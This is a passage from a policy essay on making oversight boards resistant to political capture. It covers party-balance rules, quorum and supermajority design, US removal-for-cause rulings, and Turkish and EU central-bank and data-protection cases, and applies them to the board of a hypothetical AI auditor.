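| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama | 1.92 |

Under Carter and Reagan the gap was smaller than the normal spread among donors (1 point), so the sceptics' view was reasonable at the time. By the Obama years it was almost two and a half times as wide. Reagan's appointees to the balanced agencies had much the same range of views as his senior officials in posts without a party rule. Obama's appointees to these agencies formed two separate groups, one liberal and one conservative, while his other senior officials formed a single liberal group.

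The most likely explanation is that conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans have become hard to find. There is weaker evidence that senators forced presidents to accept real opponents. In November 2013 the Senate made it much easier for the majority party to confirm nominees. If senators' resistance had been the cause, Obama could then have chosen Republicans who were more liberal, but those he chose over the following year were slightly more conservative than his earlier choices.

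Donations indicate a member's politics, but they don't show whether a board deliberates better. Even if the board deliberates no better, a dissenting member may be valuable because they can warn outsiders of problems. On the board of an AI auditor, a member from the opposition party would have enough access to notice if colleagues quietly narrowed the definition of a violation, and would have a reason to tell the legislature.

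Party-balance rules also speed up the transfer of power. In Feinstein and Hemel's example of the SEC, without the rule President Obama could have left behind five Democrats, and President Trump would have had to wait until June 2019 for a Republican majority. With a board split three to two, one Democrat's departure was enough. Historically, a new president's party has needed 13 to 14 months to gain a majority, about half the time a president needs to appoint a majority personally.

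Devins and Lewis found that presidents were taking longer to gain a party majority on these boards, because senators from the other party held up nominations until the president accepted nominees from their own party whom they trusted. But they argue that once presidents have that majority, they have more influence than before, because members now tend to follow their party. Party balance therefore preserves dissent on a board but does little to stop the majority from following the president.

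Custom can keep a board balanced between the parties as well as law can. K&L Gates' *Independent Agencies Quick Guide* (2025) lists the Federal Reserve and the NLRB among the bodies that presidents balance though no law requires it. Feinstein and Hemel found that opposition appointees at the NLRB were about as far from the president's views as those at agencies with a legal rule, though they had few NLRB cases to go on.

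The legal rules on party balance limit how many seats one party may hold but do not guarantee the other party any. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC, and the commission continued with only Republicans. This did not break the rule, because nobody has to fill the empty seats.

### Whether boards decide better

A board might be a poor choice despite its insulation if groups made slow or bad decisions. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether they do, using Princeton students and two computer games. In one game, students drew coloured balls from an imaginary urn whose mix of colours changed without warning. They had to say which way the mix had shifted, and lost points for each extra draw. In the other, they set interest rates in a simulated economy where demand would suddenly rise or fall. They scored higher the closer they kept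 unemployment and inflation to their targets, and lost points each time they changed the rate. The students played both alone and in groups, which sometimes decided by majority and sometimes had to agree unanimously.

Blinder and Morgan found that the groups made better decisions on average, by almost the same margin in both games. The groups were also no slower, even when they had to be unanimous. The published version, *Are two heads better than one?*, adds that no simple rule explained the results, such as the group following its best or its middle player, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

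In a follow-up study, *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan varied the size of the group and whether it had a leader. According to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*, 200 undergraduates played the interest rate game in groups of four or eight. The larger groups did only very slightly better, and groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. The result on leaders gives some support to limiting the powers of chairs.

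Real boards probably perform worse than these results suggest. The students in each group had the same goal, a score showed how well they had done, and nobody outside was trying to influence them. Members of a board that oversees an AI auditor may disagree about what counts as a violation and may not learn for years whether an update was a mistake. The experiments weaken the common objection that a board must be slower than a single director, but they don't show that a board is harder to capture.

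### Quorums and supermajorities

Lawmakers can also set a quorum or require a supermajority vote, which makes it harder for a board to act once someone has taken it over. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies both as options still open to Congress after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals.

A supermajority rule lengthens the takeover calculated above. If a five-member board with seven-year terms needs four votes to act, a president has to fill four seats instead of three, which takes 5.6 years instead of 4.2. If the board is also split three to two by party, the majority needs at least one vote from the other side. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, of which no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions take four votes. Neither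 party can use the commission against the other, but when the commissioners split evenly on a complaint, they usually take no action, which benefits the accused campaign.

A supermajority requirement favors whatever happens when the board does not act. If an AI auditor's board needed four votes out of five to change the specification or switch the system off, an outsider who wanted either would have to win over four members. If it also needed four votes to publish a violation, two members could block publication. An operator body would therefore need different voting rules for different decisions, with a high threshold for weakening the system and a low one for publishing its findings.

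Quorum rules carry a similar risk. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Senate could restrain a president by refusing to confirm nominees and so denying a board its quorum, but it acknowledges that the agency might then be unable to act at all. In 2025 several boards lost their quorums, mostly after the president dismissed members.

### The boards that could not act

When President Trump took office in January 2025, two of the NLRB's five seats were already empty. A week later he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, which left two members, one fewer than the law requires for a quorum. A court briefly reinstated her, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued. One of the two remaining members finished his term in August. The board had no quorum for most of the year, until the Senate confirmed two new members in December.

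Without a quorum, the NLRB's regional offices went on investigating complaints and holding union elections, but the board could not decide appeals. An employer that loses before one of the agency's judges can appeal to the board, and the judge's order does not bind it while the appeal is pending. An employer that had illegally sacked a union organiser could therefore appeal and delay reinstating that person for as long as the board lacked a quorum.

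The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who think the government has wrongly dismissed them. It has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. A retirement and a dismissal left it with one, so it could not decide appeals from April to October 2025, while the government was cutting large numbers of jobs. The delay helped the government, which was the employer in those cases and the only party that could nominate new members. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the surveillance watchdog, also lacked a quorum for most of the year.

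The White House nominated replacements for several of these boards, which suggests that it wanted to control them more than to paralyze them. Even so, the boards could not make decisions in the meantime. When a board exists to restrain someone, that person benefits from every month in which it cannot act.

Empty board seats are less likely to disable a central bank, because a government needs somebody to set interest rates. By Leubsdorf's dates, all seven seats on the Federal Reserve Board were filled only about 40% of the time between August 1979 and August 2025, and at one point only three governors remained. But presidents had their own reason to keep the Federal Reserve working. A government has much less reason to keep an AI auditor's board working if the auditor mainly reports the government's violations. In this respect, the operator body would probably be more like the Merit Systems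 Protection Board than a central bank.

The NLRB had lost its quorum before, without any dismissals. From January 2008 to March 2010 it had only two members, because the president and the Senate could not agree on others. Those two issued nearly 600 decisions, relying on authority the board had delegated to them before it lost its quorum. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law required three members, which threw those decisions into doubt. So a board cannot avoid a quorum rule by delegating its powers unless the law allows it.

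Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, argues that political give and take matters more than how Congress designs an agency or how courts rule on dismissals. The events of 2025 partly support this, since Congress could have objected far more strongly. But design also mattered. A single dismissal could paralyze the NLRB because two seats were already empty and it had no way to fill them temporarily.

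### Holdover and acting members

Some statutes prevent gaps by letting members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office, which lawyers call holding over. Federal Reserve governors may hold over indefinitely. Members of the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission may stay until roughly the end of the next annual session of Congress. NLRB members may not hold over at all, and Feinstein and Hemel point out that this gives senators an extra reason to delay a nomination, because delay leaves the seat empty instead of leaving the current member in place.

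A holdover rule, which lets members serve past the end of their terms until they are replaced, keeps a board running but weakens the fixed term. The president can leave a friendly member in place for years after the term ends and replace an unfriendly one as soon as the Senate confirms a successor. Members know this, so they are in much the same position as someone hoping for reappointment. Ellen Weintraub's term at the Federal Election Commission ended in 2007, but nobody replaced her, and she was still serving when President Trump dismissed her in 2025. Her dismissal also showed that the rule doesn't keep a seat filled when the president removes the member.

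An acting member, who serves temporarily without the Senate's approval, can also fill a vacancy. American law generally forbids acting members on independent boards, and presidents cannot appoint acting governors to the Federal Reserve. The ban has a good reason, since a president who could both dismiss members and install temporary ones could quickly take over a board. But it also leaves seats empty when the president and the Senate disagree, or when the president is in no hurry to fill them.

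The law could instead let someone who gains nothing from the vacancy, such as a court, choose temporary members, or draw them from a reserve list the Senate has already approved. It could also change what happens while a board cannot act. If a labour judge's order took effect after six months unless the board overturned it, an employer would gain much less from an empty board. An AI auditor could likewise keep running its last approved version and publish its findings automatically, though this would work only until the system needed an update.

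## Removal only for cause in American law

Staggered terms slow a takeover only if the president cannot dismiss the members who oppose it. For most of the last century, Congress could prevent such dismissals by listing the permitted reasons in an agency's statute. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC but upheld the Federal Reserve's version.

### From Myers to Collins

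The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" and sets out how officials are appointed, but it has no clause on how a president may dismiss them. The first major case on the question was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court sided with the president. Chief Justice Taft, himself a former president, reasoned that a president has to see that the laws are carried out, can do so only through subordinates, and so must be able to remove any he can no longer answer for.

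Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression", without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) held unanimously that Roosevelt had broken the law protecting commissioners from removal without cause. It also held that this law was constitutional, on the grounds that the FTC exercised no executive power and instead helped Congress by writing reports and the courts by recommending remedies. Congress later gave the members of dozens of other boards similar protection.

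*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) seemed to strengthen the exception. The Court voted 7–1 to uphold limits on dismissing an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. *A President Unbound*, an analysis on the California Law Review's website, points out that Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on Humphrey's case and its warning about the "coercive influence" of a power to dismiss. But the Court also conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree, which undercut its 1935 reasoning in Humphrey's case.

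Later majorities limited the exception to boards. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court struck down the removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the large government-backed mortgage companies. The president has since been able to remove that director at will, and in 2025 the director made the accusation that led to the Federal Reserve case.

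### Trump v. Slaughter

When President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, he told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, pursued her legal challenge to a decision. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

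Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the framers chose a single president so that voters would know whom to blame. Voters lose that clarity when an official uses the president's power badly and cannot be fired for it. Roberts also wrote that independent agencies do not stand above politics, because once freed from the president they tend to fall under the influence of Congress.

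The majority named three powers of the FTC that are executive:

- It writes binding rules, for example on which business practices count as unfair.
- It decides cases in-house, and can order a company to comply, with fines for disobedience, before any court has heard the case.
- It sues companies on behalf of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. A case against Amazon ended in a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025.

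The majority said that removal protection can survive only where an agency exercises "no part of the executive power", so an agency with any one of these powers would probably lose it.

The Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. It noted that Congress has created bodies with no such power and gave the Boy Scouts of America as an example, but that example offers little help in classifying bodies closer to government. More usefully, the Court cited a 1976 ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as assistance to Congress. An AI auditor that only reads records and publishes its findings might fit that description. If its board could also fine people or order a search to stop, it would be much closer to the FTC. However, the majority mostly discussed agencies that act against private parties and did not consider a body that only checks the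 government.

The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's leaders. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. If that reading prevails, protecting only the board of an operator body would not be enough, because the president could also control its engineers directly.

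In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful protection from the statute and left the rest of the agency intact. The president therefore acquires powers that Congress may have granted only because it expected him not to control them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenters both raised this possibility. Congress could take the powers back, but Gorsuch expected a president to veto the attempt, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

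### The dissent in Slaughter

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the majority was upsetting a practice dating to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, based on a constitutional text that contains no mention of dismissal.

Much of the disagreement concerns a debate in 1789, when the First Congress was creating the post of secretary of foreign affairs. The House deleted a clause that made the secretary "removable by the President", because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and adopted wording that assumed the president already had it. Roberts takes this to prove that the Constitution confers the power. Sotomayor replies that the House decided only whether the president could dismiss officials at all, and never considered whether Congress could set limits. Roberts treats the two questions as the same because, he argues,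 Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to the president, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

The dissent also pointed to early bodies that look partly independent. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790 included the chief justice and the vice president, whom no president can remove from those offices. The majority answered that a president could still have removed them from the commission, though it conceded that he could not have found another chief justice to fill the seat. The commission shows that early lawmakers were willing to put outsiders on an executive board, but it is weak evidence that they meant to forbid dismissal.

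Sotomayor objected on practical grounds that nobody can tell where the new rule stops, and she predicted that "chaos will follow". If deciding cases inside an agency is an executive function, it is hard to see why Tax Court judges should be safe from removal at will.

### Trump v. Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud. In June and July 2021, before she joined the bank, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she told each lender the property would be her main home for the next year, which can earn a lower interest rate. Cook denies committing fraud. President Trump called for her resignation less than half an hour after Pulte published the letter and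 announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

Cook sued, and a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her keep working. The Supreme Court left that order in place by 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Court did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, but it settled several points about how removal for cause works at the Federal Reserve.

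Courts can review the president's reasons. The government argued that the statute leaves the judgement of "cause" to the president alone. Roberts, again writing for the majority, answered that courts must interpret the word, because otherwise a president could dismiss a governor for any reason or none.

The threshold for cause is "substantial". The government wanted "cause" to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, short of a mere disagreement over policy. Cook wanted it limited to poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. The majority rejected both definitions and did not supply a complete one. A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It should then ask whether the charge really shows unfitness or whether the president wants a "more congenial" replacement. Conduct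 from before the appointment can apparently count.

Before being dismissed, a governor must receive notice, including an explanation of the evidence, and have a way to respond by a set deadline. A written exchange is enough, and the governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. The statute doesn't mention these requirements. The majority inferred them from a 1901 opinion stating that notice and a hearing are essential where an official has a fixed term. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the official in that case had lost, and that Congress says so explicitly when it wants a hearing. Congress had done so for the National Labor Relations Board in 1935, a month before it restored the "for cause" wording to the Federal Reserve's statute.

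Finally, a court may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if she is likely to win and meets the usual conditions for a temporary order. This may be the most valuable part of the decision, because a president who can keep an official out of office for a year or more during a lawsuit has often got what he wanted, even if he loses. Myers and Humphrey's executor were both suing for money, so even the successful 1935 case did not return anyone to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) contrasts Cook's treatment with that of Slaughter and of Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, whom the Court kept out of office while their cases continued. In Wilcox's case, the Court thought that letting a dismissed official continue to use her power would harm the government more than losing that power would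 harm her.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The majority based its answer on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, with directors who answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that the mere suspicion of political control would ruin the bank's credit. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, founded in 1816. President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and the country had repeated financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts concluded that the founders had kept monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement in a more complicated economy.

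Thomas thought the comparison between the Federal Reserve and the early banks failed. The early banks had no governmental power, set no official monetary policy and did not regulate other banks. The Federal Reserve's board writes binding rules, including one on debit card fees, and can fine banks $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements. Under the test in *Slaughter*, these are executive powers. The majority did not deny this but replied that the Federal Reserve has to match the principle behind the early banks, not their exact powers. It added in a footnote that Congress might not be free to give the board new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

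Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked in her dissent, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" She also wondered whether the footnote let the board keep existing regulatory powers that had little to do with monetary policy. Justice Sotomayor raised a similar objection from the other side, asking why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

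The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer logically, and only two of the nine justices, Roberts and Kavanaugh, joined both majority opinions. But the exemption is more secure than it looks from that count, because the government had conceded that the Federal Reserve's protection was constitutional and Thomas was the only justice to say it was not. The other three dissenters thought the Court should not have addressed the point yet.

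Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for deciding the question. If the Court had left it open after *Slaughter*, the president might have tried to dismiss several governors at once, and the uncertainty could have shaken the economy. This reason would not help the operators of an AI auditor, because their loss of independence would probably not move markets. They also have no eighteenth-century predecessor to cite, although Hamilton's point about suspicion applies to them rather well, since few people would trust an auditor controlled by the party it audits.

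### The committee of inquiry

The Court said that the president could try again to remove Cook if he gave her notice and an opportunity to respond. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* that it was not yet clear how a second attempt would fare.

The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) dates the start of that attempt to 7 October, when the president set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine the mortgage allegations and recommend whether to dismiss her. President Taft also convened a committee of inquiry before removing two members of a customs board, and Roberts had mentioned it in his opinion as an example of a more formal process than the law requires.

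ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists the committee's three members as Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. The committee first wanted to hear Cook in early November. ABC News reported in October that her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but did not rule out an appearance. On 3 November the committee warned that it might "draw adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Three days later both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

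In mid-November Cook declined to take part. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the panel a "façade" for a decision the president had already made. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that she would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. Lowell objected to Hassett in particular, saying he had prejudged the case. The hearing is due on 14 December 2026.

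The committee shows how a president can meet a for-cause rule in form. The Court asked for an explanation, a way to respond and a deadline, but not a neutral judge. The White House can exceed that minimum by offering a full hearing, yet the panel members owe their positions to the president, who makes the final decision and said in August 2025 that he would fire Cook if she did not resign. Cook would lend the process some credibility by attending, but if she refuses, the government can say that she turned down her chance to answer.

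A court would still have to review the cause itself, and that review could go either way. Deliberately lying to a lender is a serious crime, and it is obviously relevant to the work of someone who regulates banks. But the alleged conduct came before Cook's appointment, no court has found that it happened, and she argues that the president's real reason is that he wants lower interest rates. The majority said that judges need not be naive about pretexts, but it also called their review "deferential". American courts dislike investigating a president's motives, as Tarullo warned before the dispute began. A report from the committee might make a second dismissal harder to challenge than the first, because it would give judges findings to defer to.

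The rule has still had an effect. Cook remains in office almost 16 months after a president announced her dismissal, and no FTC commissioner could now expect to do the same. But she has spent that time defending herself, and other governors can see that they might have to do so too if they vote against the president's wishes.

Better drafting could close part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could list the causes for dismissal and specify how the hearing must work. Congress could, for example, require that people outside the president's control hear the evidence. Excluding conduct from before the appointment would remove one source of pretexts, but it would also protect an official whose real fraud was discovered only after taking office. For the board of an AI auditor, who hears an accusation may matter as much as how the law defines cause, because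 the government being audited could search tax, mortgage and security records for grounds to make one.

### How much the other agencies lost

One view is that the protection mattered a great deal and that its loss will change how agencies behave. Roberts himself gives the best argument for this in *Cook*. If any misstep could serve as an excuse for dismissal, he wrote, governors would know it, and that would affect what they said and how they voted. The same reasoning applies to other agencies. A commissioner who investigates companies close to the president has the same reason to be careful, and after *Slaughter* the president doesn't need an excuse to dismiss one.

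The other view is that agencies already followed presidents, so the ruling mostly makes the law match the practice. The FTC in 2025 is a fairly good example. President Trump chose a new chair on his first day. The old chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as departing chairs customarily do. That left two Republicans, two Democrats and a vacancy. Once the Senate confirmed a third Republican, the president's party would have controlled the commission without the president dismissing anyone. Devins and Lewis had already found that commissioners increasingly vote with their party.

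These views are compatible because they concern different decisions. On broad policy the second is probably right, since a president could usually get a cooperative majority within about a year. The protection mattered more for individual members who objected, and for the president's own appointees when he wanted something they thought improper. Such cases are rare, and they leave no public record if the threat of dismissal works, so counting votes will tend to understate the protection's value. They also matter most for an AI auditor, whose board would seldom need to resist a president's broad policy but would need at least one member who could refuse to approve a doctored update without being dismissed.

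## Protection enforced from outside the government

A rule against dismissal protects officials only while it is in force. An American president cannot repeal such a rule alone, but a government that controls the legislature or can rule by decree can change it and then dismiss the official. Turkey's president did this at the central bank. The European Union tries to prevent this by putting the rule in a treaty that no single government can amend and letting a court outside the country enforce it.

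### Turkey's three dismissals

Turkish law used to give the central bank's governor a five-year term. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, one decree removed that term and another let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor on his own. Erdoğan believes high interest rates cause inflation, whereas most economists believe they reduce it. He dismissed three governors in less than two years.

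| Date | Event | Policy interest rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya | 24% | 15.7% (June) |
| November 2020 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Uysal | 10.25% | 11.9% (October) |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Naci Ağbal | 19% | 15.6% (February) |
| December 2021 | Şahap Kavcıoğlu is governor | 14% | 36.1% |
| October 2022 | Kavcıoğlu is still governor | 10.5% | 85.5% |

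Erdoğan said he had removed Çetinkaya for not cutting rates. Uysal cut them and lost his job after the lira fell to record lows. Ağbal then raised the rate by almost nine points in four months, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase.

Turkey's inflation fell at first, to below 9% in the autumn of 2019, but reached 85.5% in 2022. Higher world energy prices contributed to the surge, but they explain only a small part of it, since inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% that year. Turkey's policy rate went from about eight points above inflation in July 2019 to 75 points below it in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let new governors raise the rate to 50%.

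### The European treaty rule

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the European Central Bank (ECB), the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies from taking instructions from any government or EU institution. It also commits governments not to try to influence them.

Article 14.2 of the EU central banks' statute, a protocol with the same legal force as the EU treaties, gives national governors a term of at least five years. It allows a country to remove its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for doing the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge a removal at the EU's Court of Justice. The Council's right to sue matters because a dismissed governor may lack the money to sue or may be willing to settle.

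Changing these rules normally requires all 27 member states to agree to the change and ratify it. A prime minister who wanted to remove a governor would therefore have to persuade 26 other countries to weaken their own central banks' protection.

Someone who thinks a national measure breaks EU law normally has to go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the law. Smits points out in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that a central bank governor can go directly to the Court of Justice. This helps most where a government has influence over its own judges.

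### Latvia suspends its governor

The first case under Article 14.2 came from Latvia, where the anti-corruption office was investigating the governor of the central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery. On 19 February 2018 the office barred him from performing his duties, required a surety and forbade him to leave the country without permission. Rimšēvičs denied the accusations, and both he and the ECB sued. Latvia uses the euro, so its governor also helps set interest rates for the whole euro area. Reuters reported that the suspension left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings.

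On 26 February 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Latvia over the suspension of its central bank governor. The court's press release, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), explains that even temporarily banning a governor from working counts as removal. Otherwise a government could get around Article 14.2 by suspending a governor and never lifting the suspension.

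The court also held that a country needs "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct before it removes a governor. Latvia's written case included no evidence of bribery, and neither did the documents behind the decision, which the court's president requested at the hearing. The judges annulled the ban without waiting for Latvia to lift it, and Rimsevics was back at the bank the next morning, according to The Baltic Times' *Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia* (2019).

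The court left Latvia's criminal courts to decide whether Rimšēvičs had taken bribes, and said it would not interfere with the investigation. It accepted that a country may sometimes have to suspend a governor, for example to stop them from obstructing an inquiry. It annulled only the ban on working, although a travel ban could also make the job difficult for someone who has to attend meetings in Frankfurt.

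The case was also easy to decide because Latvia had produced no evidence. "Sufficient indications" is a much lower standard than proof of guilt, and the court has not yet shown how it would treat thin, selective or forged evidence.

The protection was also slow. Rimšēvičs lost a year of his six-year term before he returned under the ruling for roughly the last ten months. His term ended in December 2019 with the criminal case still undecided. Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, kept working during her lawsuit.

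### Hungary abolishes its data protection supervisor

András Jóri, Hungary's data protection supervisor, had a job closer to that of an AI auditor. He checked whether the government and others handled personal data lawfully. His six-year term began in September 2008, and the law let parliament remove him only on narrow grounds and by a two-thirds vote.

In 2011 Jóri clashed with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government over questionnaires that asked citizens for their political opinions. According to Verfassungsblog's *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective* (2014), the forms carried barcodes that could link the answers to named people. Jóri ordered the agency responsible to destroy the data, and the agency took him to court.

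Orbán's party, Fidesz, had enough seats to rewrite the constitution. The new constitution's transitional rules ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, 33 months early, though Fidesz hadn't accused him of anything. A new data protection authority opened the next day under Attila Péterfalvi, whom Orbán had nominated for a nine-year term. Péterfalvi did not try to enforce the order to destroy the data.

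The European Commission, the EU's executive, sued Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early, because EU law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary argued that independence concerns how an authority works, not who leads it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). It reasoned that if a government can end terms early, officials may start to anticipate its wishes, which the court called "prior compliance".

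The court accepted that Hungary could reorganise its data protection authority. But the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one and had taken over its files, so Hungary should have arranged for Jóri to serve out his term. Hungary also could not rely on its own constitution, because a member state cannot use any domestic law to excuse a breach of EU law.

Jóri did not get his job back. Hungary had argued that it could reinstate him only by dismissing Péterfalvi, which would break the same rule again. The court replied that this concerned how to comply and did not affect whether Hungary had broken the law. At the time, Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* took the ruling to imply that Jóri should return. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the court had not specified what Hungary must do. Péterfalvi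 was still president of the authority, NAIH, when he signed its annual report in February 2025.

Several differences explain why Rimšēvičs returned to work and Jóri did not. Article 14.2 let the court annul Latvia's measure directly, but in Jóri's case the court could only declare that Hungary had broken the law and leave Hungary to remedy the breach. The Latvian ruling came after a year, while the Hungarian one took 27 months, when Jóri's original term had less than six months left. Most importantly, nobody had replaced Rimšēvičs, whereas Péterfalvi had replaced Jóri and had a protected term of his own.

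A statute for an operator body could deal with this last problem by barring any permanent successor until a court has ruled on the dismissal. A court-appointed stand-in could do the work in the meantime.

Verfassungsblog suggests that the Commission could instead have challenged the questionnaires along with the dismissal, and then asked Hungary to destroy the data. This would have undone some of what the government gained by removing Jóri, though it would not have restored him to office.

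### Ways around a secure term

Hungary also used reorganisation against other officials. It renamed and restructured the Supreme Court, which abolished the job of the court's president, András Baka. Baka won at the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, but only in 2016. The government replaced the members of the election commission and the media board in a similar way. The EU court's rule that officials should serve out their terms applies only if the tasks stay the same. A government could try to avoid it by giving an AI auditor's successor a somewhat different remit and claiming that it was a new body.

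A government can also shorten terms for a whole group. Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which opened up about a tenth of the most senior judicial posts. The European Commission challenged this as age discrimination and won quickly. By Verfassungsblog's account, Hungary delayed until the judges had left, then compensated those who promised not to reclaim their jobs, which let the government keep its new judges.

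A government can also leave the official in place and reduce their influence. Hungary's central bank law of 2011 would have added a deputy governor and more members to the council that sets interest rates, so the government could have outvoted the governor, András Simor, without dismissing him. The EU had more success in this case. Hungary wanted an international loan at the time, and EUbusiness' *EU closes Hungary central bank infringement case* (2012) reports that the Commission dropped its case after parliament amended the law. Simor served until his term ended in March 2013. The treaty did not prevent Orbán from then appointing his economy minister, György Matolcsy, to succeed him.

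Prosecution may be the hardest method to block, because no sensible rule would exempt officials from criminal law. Under the ruling in the Latvian case, a government must at least show some evidence to judges it does not control. This protection is weaker if the government also controls the police who collect the evidence.

A government may not need a formal step to put pressure on an official, and a treaty can do very little about informal pressure. Peers (2014), writing about Jóri's case, points to informal pressures such as an official's prospects of finding work after losing the post.

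### When the protected officials belong to the old government

Entrenchment means making a rule hard to change, and it protects bad rules and bad officials as well as good ones. Hungary faced this problem in 2026, when the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won the April election after 16 years of Fidesz government. Officials chosen by Fidesz still held many of the most important posts, and Magyar called on them to resign.

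Tisza had 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. On 13 July it passed an amendment that ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, shortened the terms of various other officials and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). Fidesz boycotted the vote as anti-democratic, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Sulyok signed the amendment himself (ABC News, *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*, 2026). The prosecutor general resigned a few days later, and Xinhua's *Hungary's prosecutor general resigns* (2026) quotes Magyar calling him "another Orban puppet".

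These methods closely resemble those Fidesz used. The difference in purpose may well justify them, since the amendment also restored the constitutional court's full jurisdiction, and the European Commission praised the new government's efforts to restore the rule of law. But it is hard to write a tenure rule that depends on why an official is being removed. A rule strong enough to keep Jóri in office in 2011 would probably have kept Orbán's appointees in office in 2026 too. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, it would still have had a large majority but could not have passed the amendment alone.

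Mihály Varga, a former Fidesz finance minister, kept his job as governor of the central bank. The economist Péter Róna thinks Magyar wanted to avoid uncertainty in the markets (László, 2026, *Róna Péter tudja, miért tartja posztján Varga Mihályt Magyar Péter*). The treaty would also have made dismissing Varga legally risky, so it is hard to say which consideration mattered more.

Article 14.2 covers only governors, and the finance minister did move against others at Varga's bank. Molnár (2026), in *Két tagot is visszahív az MNB felügyelőbizottságából a pénzügyminiszter*, reported in July that the minister was recalling two members of the bank's supervisory board and planned a bill to cut board members' fees.

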